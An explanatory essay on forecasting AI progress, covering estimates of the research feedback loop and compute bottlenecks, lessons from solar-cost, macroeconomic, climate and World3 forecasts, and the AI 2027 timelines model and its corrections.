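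The tenfold figure is a 2026 estimate that covers every stage of building a model, whereas the threefold figure covers only pretraining. With the higher estimate, the gain per point only needs to be about 7%, so the existing 9% would be enough. The 2.5-fold figure comes from a study of pretraining, which found that algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold a year for small ones. This suggests that part of the benefit of better algorithms depended on growing computing power. If computing power stopped growing, better algorithms might add fewer points than the calibration assumes.

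The fourfold uplift is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say. In a METR survey, technical workers estimated their own gain at between 1.4-fold and twofold. Research also needs compute as well as labour. Whitfill, one of Cunningham's co-authors, cites a press report that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, which makes labour's share 41%. If the elasticity of research with respect to labour equals that share, a fourfold gain for staff makes research only 1.8 times as productive, or 3.6% per point.

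Averaging over 16 points can also hide a recent rise in the gain per point. If Anthropic's staff had gained nothing from the first eight points, the gain from the last eight would be above the threshold. No one has shown that this happened, but Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising. They point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

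Most of the doubts about the uplift suggest that it is lower than estimated, so AI research was probably still below the threshold at the time of the calculation. It is much less clear how far below, and a single average can't show when the loop will cross the threshold. In their note for METR, two of the authors call the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft", and they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

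Still, with this model, someone who expects an explosion and someone who doesn't can agree on what to measure now and on what value would change their minds. Yudkowsky and Hanson could not agree on what past evidence would settle their argument. But the quantity is poorly measured. Estimates of yearly algorithmic progress range from 1.5-fold to tenfold, and that range alone changes the estimated return to research almost sixfold.

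### Can researchers do without more experiments?

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, however quickly they think. Whitfill and Wu ask how well labour can replace research compute in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). If the elasticity of substitution between them is above 1, enough thinking can make up for scarce chips, for example through better-designed small experiments. Growth can then explode if λ exceeds β, as in Ord's version of Jones's equation. If the elasticity is below 1, the supply of chips limits research effort no matter how many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as algorithms improve, in which case human researchers could eventually cause one without AI.

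Whitfill and Wu infer the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from what AI companies bought as compute became cheaper relative to salaries. If compute becomes 10% cheaper relative to salaries and a company responds by increasing its compute per employee by 26%, the elasticity is about 2.6. Their 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 give an estimate of 2.58, which means labour can easily replace compute.

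The result changes completely if companies have to test ideas on models almost as large as their best ones, because a useful experiment then takes more computing power each year. When Whitfill and Wu counted these near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, their estimate of the elasticity dropped to −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all.

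Across their checks, the estimates range from 0.89 to 2.77 for raw compute and from −0.77 to 0.13 for experiments. They call the results qualitatively similar in all cases. However, just calculating the price of compute differently moves the raw compute estimate below the threshold of 1, to 0.89.

The data are also thin. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the data can't show what companies do when that number changes. They warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason. A later estimate, cited by Cunningham and his co-authors, is that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute for experiments in 2024 and 10% for final training runs. That ratio of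 research to training compute is 27 times as high as the one Whitfill and Wu assumed, though the two sources may define research differently.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI as saying it knows of no good estimate of how far experiments and insight depend on each other. That is still roughly true. The study's most useful result is that the answer depends on whether experiments have to grow with the largest models. Whitfill adds that the elasticity could fall over time, so progress might take off and then fizzle out.

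### If AI did all the research

The calibration describes the present, when people still do much of the work. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, ask what would happen if AI did all of it. They use estimates of λ/β from three areas of AI research. The central values are between 1.2 and 1.9, and any value above 1 means that progress would accelerate. With the average values of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 31%. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

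These estimates are very uncertain. The 90% intervals for the three areas run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so only the third excludes values below 1. A λ of 1.40 is also odd because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas λ should be at most 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. One likely reason is that computing power grew along with the number of researchers, and the estimate attributes the effects of both to the researchers. Chan and colleagues accept that this could make the estimates too high, but they note that most of the estimates also leave out progress after pretraining.

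The three estimates come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. According to a summary posted with it, the returns shrink to about a third of their value, and fall below 1, if compute accounts for two thirds of research effort. An acceleration that looks likely when only labour is counted may therefore not happen if research also depends on experiments.

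It is also unclear what a larger AI workforce would achieve. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computing power could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's systems. In the usual models, every doubling of the workforce speeds up progress by the same proportion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* finds this implausible, because extra researchers help only if the work divides into useful tasks they can do at the same time.

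A large number of AI researchers may also be a poor substitute for more able ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that the standard model implies some number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, a leading researcher behind the early GPT models. The paper therefore separates the share of research tasks AI can do from the amount of research AI does per unit of compute. With this distinction, the feedback could be weaker or stronger than a headcount suggests, since an AI that produces better ideas might achieve what millions of copies of a weaker one could not.

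### Loops through chips and money

AI can also speed up research in other fields that then help AI. Suppose that software and chip design each have a feedback strength of 0.6, and that a 1% improvement in either one speeds up research in the other by 0.5%. If both improve by 1%, research in each speeds up by 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1%. Because this is more than 1%, the two fields accelerate together, although neither could do so alone.

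Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, work out when growth accelerates for any number of fields. They put all the strengths into a matrix, with a row and a column for each field. Growth accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which combines all the loops into one number, exceeds 1. In the example, it is 1.1. They also include a loop through the economy, in which higher output pays for more research.

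In a simple simulation that Davidson and colleagues based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and only 5% automation in other fields produce infinite growth within six years. Counting only the feedback through software may therefore underestimate the total. But they assume full automation of software research, so the six-year figure doesn't predict when that automation will arrive.

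Adding the economic loop to the calibration would require five more elasticities. Cunningham and colleagues find little direct evidence on how much a more capable AI raises output. In a survey they cite of more than 5,000 executives, nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years. The loop is easier to see inside an AI company, where revenue from better models pays for chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues leave out the wider economic loops partly because they expect them to work more slowly than research on algorithms.

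### Shares of code and shares of compute

AI companies report steep increases in their own use of AI. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of Anthropic's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26% in a few months of 2026. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. At OpenAI, the share of research compute used to run coding models rose a hundredfold in six months.

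These figures show that AI is doing far more of the work, but not how much faster research goes when a model improves by one point. If AI wrote all of a company's code, its share could not rise any further, but the next model could still double the pace of research or leave it unchanged. Lines of code are also a poor measure of research, because AI may write longer programs or write code for experiments that then wait weeks for chips. This limits what can be concluded from an eightfold rise in lines of code, even though over the same 16 points it would be about 14% per point, close to the threshold.

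The calibration needs the effect of better models alone, but companies have also been giving their staff more computing power to run them. OpenAI's hundredfold rise is in computing power, and its importance depends on the starting point. A rise from 0.01% to 1% of research compute would hardly matter, while one from 0.5% to 50% would transform the company.

Cunningham and colleagues offer a second way to calculate the gain per point. They multiply the share of research spending that pays for running AI by the percentage increase in AI workers that one extra point is worth. Older studies suggest that this increase is 15 to 30%. At the high end, a company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI to reach the 15% threshold, but at the low end even the whole budget would not quite be enough. The calculation assumes that companies divide their budgets efficiently,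 and the 15 to 30% comes from combining two studies of different models and tasks, so the result is only a rough check.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a test by METR that comes closer to measuring what AI adds. METR gave AI agents money to spend on making the training of a small language model faster. People who had worked on the same problem implied in interviews that human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars per run. This suggests that agents soon run out of easy ideas, although the evidence comes from a single run on one small problem.

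The speed of AI progress can't replace these measurements. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a similar threshold from a model in which each improvement affects research after a delay. More money or chips can make progress fast while the feedback is below the threshold, and progress can at first look ordinary even when the feedback is above it. A steady doubling time on METR's chart is therefore only weak evidence against self-sustaining acceleration.

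### What the laboratories could publish

Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies for data that would fill the gaps in their calibration. Their main requests are:

| Data | What forecasters could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Training compute of models since 2024 | How fast algorithms are improving |
| Algorithmic efficiency at several model sizes | Whether better algorithms help without more computing power |
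| Research staff by seniority and role | How fast human research effort is growing |
| Spending on experiments, by area and year | How far experiments limit progress |
| Spending on running AI for research | How much AI contributes to research effort |
| Total research spending, with an index of input prices | Whether the estimate of research effort is right |
| Results of AI working alone on real training problems | What AI can achieve without people |
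| Interviews with staff about AI's weaknesses | Which tasks may become bottlenecks |

Companies could test whether labour can replace experiments by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of each. This would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version that varies AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. Managers' guesses may be wrong, but they would still be better evidence about the bottleneck than the share of code written by AI.

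Companies may not want to publish their research budgets. Chan and colleagues therefore propose that governments consider requiring companies to file standard reports with regulators and independent auditors. These would include how each company divides its research spending between people, experiments and running AI. Outside forecasters would benefit only if regulators or auditors published some of the results.

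A randomised trial of better models would give the most direct evidence. A company could give some teams its newest model and others an older one, then compare how much research each group completes. If the models were one point apart, the company would have to distinguish a gain of 9% from one of 15%. If they were four points apart, it would have to distinguish 41% from 75%, which is easier. The company would still need a way to count research results, and would have to keep some teams on the older model until the trial ended.

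## Which approach has forecast better in other fields?

Nobody can check a forecast of superintelligence yet. In other fields, people have forecast with both fitted trends and structural models for decades, and many of those forecasts can now be checked. Trends did far better on the cost of solar power, and physical models did well on global warming. Neither method predicted much about national economies. A 1972 model of the world economy has matched the data fairly well so far, but it is too early to test its most important prediction.

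### Solar power and 62 technologies

Energy-economy models are structural models of how the world produces and uses energy, and governments rely on them to plan climate policy. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), Rupert Way and three co-authors collected 2,905 of these models' projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was 2.6% a year, and none reached 6%. The cost actually fell by about 15% a year.

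Over ten years, these rates lead to very different costs:

| Yearly fall in cost | Cost after ten years, if it starts at 100 |
|---|---|
| 2.6% (average model projection) | 77 |
| 6% (above every model projection) | 54 |
| 10% (past trend for solar modules) | 35 |
| 15% (actual) | 20 |

The 10% trend comes from *How predictable is technological progress?*, in which Farmer and Lafond (2015) expected solar modules to keep getting cheaper at about their past rate. Modules are only one part of a solar power system, so the comparison is rough. Still, applying that trend in 2010 would have given a forecast closer to the actual cost than any of the 2,905 projections, though still too high.

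The modellers' assumptions probably caused more of the error than their equations did. Many models set a minimum cost for solar power or a limit on how fast it could spread, and the industry went past both. The experts had sensible reasons for caution. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond and colleagues (2017) based a forecast on total solar production continuing to grow by 32% a year, but noted that most published forecasts assumed a slowdown, partly because the sun doesn't always shine and storing energy is difficult.

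Solar power might be a lucky example, since it is famous for getting cheaper unusually fast. Nagy and colleagues (2013), whose findings *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes, ran a broader test on 62 technologies. They fitted several simple laws to the early part of each cost record and compared the forecasts with what came later. One was a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. Another was Wright's law,

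cost = c × (total production so far)^(−w)

in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind.

The two laws perform similarly because production has usually grown at a steady rate. If total production grows by 32% a year and cost falls by 10%, the exponent w in Wright's law is about 0.38, and each doubling of production makes the product about 23% cheaper. As long as production grows at that rate, both laws give the same forecast. If that growth rate halved, Wright's law would predict a fall of only about 5% a year, while Moore's law would still predict 10%. The record can't show which law a government should use when deciding whether to subsidise solar panels. Wright's law at least includes a cause, production, although it doesn't explain how production lowers costs.

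Nagy and colleagues also measured how errors grow with the length of the forecast. They measured error on a logarithmic scale, and its square root typically rose in a straight line by 2.5% a year. If the error starts near zero, doubling the length of the forecast therefore roughly quadruples the error on that scale.

Farmer and Lafond treated Moore's law as a random walk with a drift. The cost falls by a constant percentage each year, plus or minus a random shock that later years don't reverse. If the shocks are independent, a forecast h years ahead from m years of data has

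variance of the error = K² × (h + h²/m)

where K is the typical size of one year's shock. The first term comes from future shocks, and the second comes from not knowing the true slope. Suppose K is 15%. With 30 years of data, a two-year forecast is typically off by a factor of 1.24, and with only five years of data by 1.29. For a ten-year forecast, the factor is 1.7 with the longer record and 2.3 with the shorter one. A short record therefore does little harm to a short forecast but a lot to a long one. Solar modules strayed far from their trend in the early 2000s, so Farmer and Lafond gave their forecast to 2030 fairly wide margins.

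### National economies

Many central banks forecast with *dynamic stochastic general equilibrium* (DSGE) models. These describe households and firms that plan ahead, and economists developed them partly in response to Lucas's argument that fitted relations stop holding when policy changes. In 2007 Smets and Wouters published one of the best known, a model of the American economy that uses seven data series, including output, inflation, wages and hours worked.

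Edge and Gürkaynak (2010), in *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?*, tested this model on forecasts made from 1992 to 2004. They re-estimated it for each date on which US Federal Reserve staff had issued a forecast, using only the data available at the time. They then compared its forecasts with the staff's and with those of a statistical model that predicts each of the seven data series from recent values of all seven. The DSGE model usually had the smallest errors.

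This was a very modest victory, because predicting the average for the whole period every time would have worked about as well as any of the three methods, although nobody could have known that average in advance. The DSGE forecasts explained 13% of the variation in inflation for the quarter already under way and almost none for later quarters. For economic growth, they explained less than 10% at every horizon. The Federal Reserve's staff explained 48% of the variation in current inflation, but only 8% a quarter later. The DSGE model's 95% range for inflation six quarters ahead was 3.6 percentage points wide.

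All the methods failed to predict the recession that began at the end of 2007, and then failed to predict how deep it would be. The DSGE model had no financial sector, and it predicted deeply negative interest rates because its equations didn't rule them out. Private forecasters, who could take current news into account, did better as each quarter approached.

Edge and Gürkaynak don't think these failures refute the model. Suppose a central bank sees that inflation is heading for 4% and raises interest rates until the forecast is back at 2%. Inflation will then end up at 2% plus or minus whatever the bank did not foresee. The better the bank is at controlling inflation, the less there is left to forecast, so even a correct model will look useless. They concede that a wrong model in which inflation varies randomly around a constant would also imply that there is little to forecast, so the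 argument defends the DSGE model but isn't evidence for it. Forecasts of AI could run into the same problem. If a model predicted dangerously fast progress in 2029 and governments responded by capping training runs, the slow progress that followed would not show that the model had been wrong.

Gürkaynak, Kısacıkoğlu and Rossi (2013) later compared the model with simpler ones in *Do DSGE Models Forecast More Accurately Out-of-Sample than VAR Models?* and found that no method was best throughout. For growth, an equation that used only past growth usually did best one quarter ahead, and the DSGE model did best two years ahead. For inflation, the results were reversed. The seven-series statistical model that economists normally used as the benchmark was easy to beat because it had too many parameters, and a three-series version often forecast better. In several cases the DSGE model did worse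 in the last few years of the test, which were the first years that Smets and Wouters had not seen when they designed it.

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York has used its own DSGE model in real time since 2011. Del Negro, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The New York Fed DSGE Model*, report that the model was about as accurate as private forecasters before the Covid pandemic and somewhat less accurate afterwards.

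McDonald and Shalizi (2022), in *Empirical Macroeconomics and DSGE Modeling in Statistical Perspective*, tested whether the Smets-Wouters model captures the structure of the economy. They mislabelled its data, for example by entering hours worked as inflation and investment as hours worked. There are 5,039 ways to mislabel the seven series. They estimated the model on 200 quarters and tested its forecasts on the next 51. On one measure, 38% of the mislabelled versions forecast better than the correct one, and on another, 51% did. However, none of the mislabelled versions fitted the first 200 quarters better when the measure of fit included how plausible economists consider each parameter's value. Still, if the equations described how wages and investment behave, swapping the two should usually have made the forecasts worse.

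They also used the model to generate up to 275 years of artificial data and tried to recover the parameters they had put in. Some estimates never came close, such as the response of labour supply to wages, which came out 93% too low. The forecasts stopped improving after about a century of data, and by then they were on average slightly worse than forecasts made with the true parameters. A model can therefore have very inaccurate parameters and still forecast almost as well as the correct version. The inaccurate parameters do little harm while the economy keeps behaving as before, but they could badly mislead someone who uses the model to predict the effect of a new policy.

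### Seventeen climate projections

Climate models have a better record. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the warming that followed. Ten were consistent with observations, meaning that uncertainty in the measurements and the projections could explain the difference. Four projected too much warming and three too little.

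A climate projection depends on the physics in the model and on an assumption about future emissions. As RealClimate (2019) explains, some old models assumed that the air would contain 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2020, and even perfect physics would then have given the wrong temperature. Hausfather and colleagues separated the two by calculating

implied warming = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing)

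where *forcing* is the extra heating from greenhouse gases and other human influences, in watts per square metre, and 3.7 is the forcing from doubling carbon dioxide. Suppose the temperature rises by 0.5°C while forcing rises by 1 watt. The implied warming from a doubling is 1.85°C. A model that projected a 1°C rise because it assumed 2 watts would have overestimated the warming by a factor of two, but its implied warming would be exactly right.

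On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. The best known is the middle scenario that James Hansen and colleagues published in 1988, which overestimated warming by about 54%. Forcing in the scenario grew 27% faster than actual forcing. Correcting for that reduces the error to roughly 21%, which is within the uncertainty. Nordhaus, who had attacked *World Dynamics* for its lack of data, made one of the 17 projections in 1977. His projection also overestimated warming but was consistent with observations after the correction.

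The correction doesn't improve every result. Hausfather and colleagues gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change. The average was 0.69 both before and after the correction. Several models from the 1970s had two errors that partly cancelled out. They left out the time oceans take to warm up, which made them too sensitive, and greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too weak. One of them scored 0.91 for temperature but only 0.41 for the relation between forcing and temperature. So a faulty model can produce an accurate forecast, and separating the inputs can reveal this.

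A score against "no change" doesn't show whether the models beat a fitted trend, but for the earliest models the two comparisons are nearly the same. In the early 1970s scientists thought the world had been cooling for several decades, so a forecaster extending the temperature record would not have predicted the warming that followed. The models predicted it because they included the effect of carbon dioxide. By 2001, a straight line through the previous thirty years would probably have done well too.

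Readers could check AI forecasts in the same way. If a forecast of effective compute and capability turns out too high, they could ask whether companies spent less than the forecaster assumed, or whether each doubling of effective compute brought a smaller gain. They can do this only if the forecaster published the assumed spending along with the date.

### World3 and the limits to growth

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) used a model called World3 to simulate the world up to 2100. The model tracks population, births, deaths, industrial output, food, services, natural resources and pollution, according to the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021). The book concluded that if the world kept pursuing growth, food production, industrial output and eventually population would decline before 2100. American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament*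 (2012) reports that the book has sold 10 million copies and lists its many critics. A group at the University of Sussex wrote a rebuttal longer than the book.

One of Nordhaus's objections to Forrester's earlier world model has held up well. The model assumed faster population growth, but birth rates fell as countries became richer. His objection that it left out technological progress is harder to judge, because it depends on whether technology will keep improving fast enough. In the small model that Nordhaus built in 1992, output per person kept growing as long as technology improved by more than 0.25% a year. If so much depends on this rate, a model that sets it to zero has largely assumed its conclusion. Allen (1975), in *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, a critique published by RAND, also found that the modellers had overstated their model's suitability.

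World3 has done better in comparisons with later data. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023) describes two studies by Graham Turner, who found that the book's standard scenario, which ends in collapse, fitted the data best after 30 years and again after 40. *Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021) compared four scenarios with more recent data. In the two that fitted best, growth stops within about a decade and decline follows. Only one of the two ends in collapse, caused mainly by pollution, including greenhouse gases. The scenario with the mildest decline fitted worst.

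Herrington's comparison is weaker support for World3 than it sounds. Herrington found that the differences between the scenarios were rarely large and sometimes insignificant, because the scenarios look much alike until about now. The data up to 2020 mainly confirm that population and industrial output kept rising, which a forecaster could also have predicted in 1972 by extending the existing trends. Herrington also used the 2005 version of World3, whose builders had seen three decades of data unavailable to the original team. World3 differs from a simple trend in predicting that growth will stop, which should happen by the early 2030s in the two scenarios closest to the data.

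American Scientist compares the method behind World3 with that of the climate models that policymakers take more seriously. Both simulate quantities that feed back on one another, so the computing is similar. They differ mainly in where the relations between those quantities come from. Physicists can measure in a laboratory how much heat carbon dioxide absorbs, without using the temperature record that the model has to predict, but nobody can independently measure how a given level of world pollution will affect harvests and deaths in 2050. Climate modellers also adjust some parameters to match past temperatures, particularly for processes too small for the model to simulate, but they have much less freedom to choose the central relation.

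### What decided the results

The table compares the four fields on two conditions that might explain these results.

| Field | Better record | Did separate evidence establish the main causes? | Did conditions stay within past experience? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | Fitted trend | Only partly | Yes, production kept growing steadily |
| National economies | Neither | Only partly | Until the crisis of 2008 |
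| Climate | Structural model | Yes, physics | No, greenhouse gases passed earlier levels |
| World3 | Undecided | Hardly | Mostly, so far |

A structural model did clearly better only for climate, where the causes were well known and the recent trend was misleading. Trends forecast solar power better because the industry kept growing in the same way and the modellers had underestimated how far costs could fall. The length of the record alone mattered less. Von Foerster's population data covered almost two thousand years, but his curve still failed when people began to have fewer children. Smets and Wouters had about 40 years of quarterly data, which was not enough to estimate 36 uncertain parameters precisely. Moore's law has only a starting value and a slope, so it can be fitted to a much shorter record.

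For superintelligence, the causes are not well established. Forecasters know fairly well how the price of computing has fallen, but they have only rough estimates of how much AI speeds up research and how quickly ideas become harder to find. When Cunningham and colleagues changed one input at a time in their calculation, the strength of the feedback ranged from 0.23 to 1.18, which includes values that imply fading growth and values that imply an explosion. Structural models of AI are therefore closer to DSGE models or World3 than to climate models. They could improve faster than DSGE models or World3, because an AI company can run experiments on its own research, whereas nobody can rerun the world economy with different birth rates.

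Conditions may stay close to past experience for another year or two, but after that AI systems might do most of the research, which has no precedent in the data. METR's time-horizon series is also short, covering about seven years. If time horizons behaved like the technology costs that Farmer and Lafond studied, uncertainty about the slope would contribute about a fifth of the variance in a two-year forecast and half in a seven-year forecast. For a line fitted only to models since 2024, that uncertainty would contribute half the variance in a forecast of about three years. The record of other technologies therefore gives some support to an extrapolation to 2028, but very little to one to 2040.

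Experts who thought bottlenecks would force solar power to slow down were badly wrong. People who expect rapid AI progress could compare today's sceptics, who also point to bottlenecks, to those experts. But von Foerster's critics also expected a steep curve to bend, and they were right. Before the outcomes were known, the two curves looked equally convincing to anyone who ignored the reasons behind them. The solar case is still a good argument against putting a hard limit, such as a fixed share of tasks that AI will never do, into a model without strong evidence for it.

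Four fields can't settle which method is better for AI. They are not a random sample, and some are famous because one method did far better than the other. The quality of the forecasters also varied along with the method. An energy model without cost floors might have predicted solar prices quite well, so the result there may reflect that assumption rather than the type of model. Each test also used a quantity that people had been measuring for decades, such as a price or a temperature, whereas no system has reached superintelligence and nobody has agreed on a scale for measuring it. The success of a fitted trend for solar panels also shows little about what happens when a technology starts to improve itself, because solar panels did not design their successors.

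## What happens when a trend and a model are combined?

Forecasters can combine a fitted trend with a structural model by taking the starting point and recent pace from the trend, then adding equations for what might speed it up or slow it down. The most detailed attempt to do this for AI comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. Between April 2025 and January 2026, he moved his median date for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks about two and a half years later. By August, he had moved it about two years earlier. The group has published reasons for most of these changes, so readers can see how much came from new evidence and how much from new assumptions.

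### The model behind AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described in detail in *AI 2027* how superhuman AI might arrive within a few years. They later added a note explaining that 2027 had been the year they thought most likely for AGI, and that their medians were later. The most likely year and the median can differ a lot. If the chance is 20% in 2027, 10% in each of the next two years, and the rest is spread thinly over several decades, 2027 is the most likely year but the median falls after 2029. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), when *AI 2027* was published Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. Several newspapers later compared the old most likely year with the new medians, which made the delay in the forecasts look longer than it was.

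A detailed story is also less likely to come true than a vague one. Lifland accepted this in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), but thought it useful to work through specific hypotheses even when each one is unlikely.

The numerical forecast published with the story was for a *superhuman coder*, an AI system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. This is far short of superintelligence. *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, a later defence of the forecast, summarises the two methods used. The simpler one extended METR's time-horizon trend until the horizon was long enough for a superhuman coder. The other estimated when AI would reach the top score on a benchmark of AI research tasks, and how long it would then take to go from that to real work at an AI company.

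The time-horizon method already contained some structure, because it modelled AI systems speeding up research as they improved. It also gave a 45% weight to each doubling of the horizon taking less time than the last. With the other settings at their medians, the method predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 if doubling times shrank and in September 2028 if they stayed constant.

### Infinity after 45 months

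Suppose the horizon is 15 minutes, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The second doubling takes 4.05 months and the third 3.65. After n doublings, the total time in months is

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + ... = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n)

As n grows, 0.9^n approaches zero, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months.

| Doublings | Horizon | Months if every doubling takes 4.5 | Months if each is 10% shorter |
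|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 hours | 22.5 | 18.4 |
| 10 | 256 hours | 45 | 29.3 |
| 13 | about 2,000 hours | 58.5 | 33.6 |
| 20 | about 130 working years | 90 | 39.5 |
| Unlimited | infinite | never | 45 |

The feedback equation dA/dt = kA^r produces the same curve when r is about 1.15. Choosing to make each doubling 10% shorter than the last therefore means assuming an explosive feedback exponent without examining any feedback. If each doubling were 5% shorter, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours after 44 months and infinity after 90. At 15%, it would reach 2,000 hours after 26 months and infinity after 30.

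In June 2025, a physicist who writes under the name titotal published "A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models". One of its main objections was that the forecast date hardly depended on the starting horizon. If the starting horizon in the example were 15 seconds instead of 15 minutes, it would need about six more doublings to reach 2,000 hours, but these would come at the end, when the formula makes doublings short. The date would be only five months later, compared with more than two years later if every doubling took the same time.

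A forecaster who learned that AI was so much worse at long tasks could also change the first doubling time or the 10%. But the curve doesn't represent causes, so it provides no basis for choosing new values.

titotal's other main objection was that neither data nor theory supported the shrinking doublings. Many different curves fit the past horizons about equally well and lead to very different dates. When titotal ran the model backwards, it also matched neither the earlier horizons nor plausible past values for how much AI had sped up research.

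### What the group conceded

Lifland and his colleagues traced much of the poor fit to the past to a bug in their code, which miscalculated how AI's help grows between today's systems and a superhuman coder. Fixing it moved the median forecast nine months later. All the corrections together moved the time-horizon method's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The corrected curve, in which each doubling takes less time than the last, fitted earlier time horizons much better, but they admitted that this was luck, since they had not tested the fit before publishing. They paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson.

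They also conceded that their argument for shrinking doublings had been underdeveloped, but they kept the assumption and said they should have given it more than 45%. An AI system that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, since METR defines a task's length by how long people take. For the horizon to become infinite with a finite amount of effective compute, it must at some point grow faster than exponentially. They also argued that the skills needed for very long tasks overlap. Going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks may require new abilities, while a system that can manage a 1,000-year project probably has most of what it needs for a 2,000-year one.

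The first argument is sound, but it doesn't establish when the curve bends. The horizon could double at a steady rate until 2035 and then shoot up, which would give a much later date than doubling times that shorten from the start. The second argument supports an earlier bend, though no one has measured how much the skills overlap. The available data didn't settle the matter either, and METR's own comparison of curves had favoured a plain exponential.

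titotal and the group disagreed most about whether to publish such a forecast at all. titotal wanted a model to have a strong theoretical basis or a good record before anyone made decisions with it, and declined to offer an alternative because precise yearly forecasts would only make people overconfident. Lifland replied that people can't avoid the question. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, pays a high cost now for a career that AGI might cut short. A student who ignores AGI as too speculative is in effect assuming that it is far away. Lifland considered a flawed model combined with intuition better than intuition alone, and pointed out that a published model lets others find its mistakes.

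The correction process supports him on that last point. Critics found errors that shifted the forecast by more than two years because they could read the code, and nobody could have checked an intuition that way. But the size of the correction also supports titotal, since it shows that even the best available model can be too inaccurate to distinguish 2027 from 2030. A student would need to know about that inaccuracy as well as the median forecast.

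### The AI Futures Model, step by step

In December 2025 the group replaced its forecast with the AI Futures Model. It simulates a leading AI company whose software research depends on people, AI and computing power:

1. The forecaster enters the future growth of the company's computing power and human staff. Both grow more slowly in later years, as chips, money and recruits become harder to find.
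2. AI systems take over a growing share of coding as they improve. Human and AI coders together determine how fast the company can prepare experiments.
3. Coding labour and computing power combine to produce experiments. Neither can fully replace the other, so a company with unlimited coders would still have to wait for chips.
4. *Research taste*, the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from them, determines how much the company gains from each experiment. AI systems also get better at this.
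5. The resulting research effort makes the software more efficient, but each further gain is harder to find, as in Jones's equation. Efficiency multiplied by training compute gives effective compute, and more effective compute makes AI better at both coding and research taste.

These steps determine how fast effective compute grows, but not how much of it AI needs to do all the coding. Cotra and Davidson estimated similar requirements by comparing AI with the human brain, with a range of many orders of magnitude. The AI Futures Model uses METR's trend instead. The forecaster chooses the time horizon at which AI could replace all the company's programmers, and the model calculates the effective compute required from the relation between past horizons and effective compute.

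For example, suppose the horizon at 80% reliability is four hours, and an AI system needs a horizon of 2,000 hours to replace the programmers. The horizon has to double nine times. If it has been doubling every four months while effective compute grew 11.25-fold a year, nine doublings correspond to three years of growth, or about 1,400 times today's effective compute. The trend gives this target, and the equations then determine whether the company reaches it in three years, sooner because AI speeds up research, or later because it runs out of new chips.

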